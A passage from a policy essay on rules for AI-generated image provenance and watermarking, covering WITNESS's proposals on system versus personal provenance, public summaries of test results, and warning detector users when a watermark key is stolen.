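WITNESS divides a file's history into system provenance, which records the tools and models used and their order, and personal provenance, which links the file to individuals or sensitive circumstances. It would require system provenance and omit personal provenance unless the responsible person chose to include it. The final code makes most of this history optional.

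A fuller record would not stop a thief from using the app maker's watermark key. But if the file still had the camera's signature and a complete editing history, the photographer whose flood picture now carries a false watermark could use them to dispute the detector's result.

Google warns that attackers could use device numbers or signing certificates in such records to track and harass people. It adds that someone could place a fake over a genuine signed picture and benefit from the original signature. WITNESS's division addresses much, but not all, of the privacy objection, because a camera's serial number describes a tool but can also identify its owner. The rules would have to treat such details as personal even though they are technically about the system.

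### Publishing test results

WITNESS also wants companies to publish summaries of their tests, the problems they found and what they did about them. Where full publication is impossible, under its proposal, anyone could request the documents without giving a reason, subject to protection for trade secrets. At present, regulators can ask for a signatory's documents, but the public has no such right under the code.

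WITNESS based this partly on the idea that signing the code creates a presumption of compliance, which EU lawmakers have since ruled out. The argument still has some force, because regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and outsiders cannot judge that without evidence. Since companies already have to run the tests, a summary would take little extra work. The greater risk is that attackers would learn of a weakness before the company had fixed it, so publication could wait until the repair is done, as it did with Amazon's Titan watermark.

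Reporting would be most useful for wrong answers such as those from the faulty threshold, but it could not reveal a backdoor that the company's own tests had missed.

### Warning people about a stolen key

None of the three groups proposes a prompt public warning when someone steals a watermark key. WITNESS's summaries might eventually mention the theft, but by then the newspaper could already have rejected the genuine flood photograph.

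If a watermark key is stolen, the operator could post a warning in the detector, which everyone who relies on the watermark has to use. The warning could give the estimated date of the theft and advise users to look for other evidence. Some people would use it to dismiss correct results about their own AI-generated pictures, but without it, every user would keep trusting a watermark that the operator knew a thief could forge. A newspaper could still rely on a signed, dated result it had downloaded before the theft, because the thief did not have the key then.
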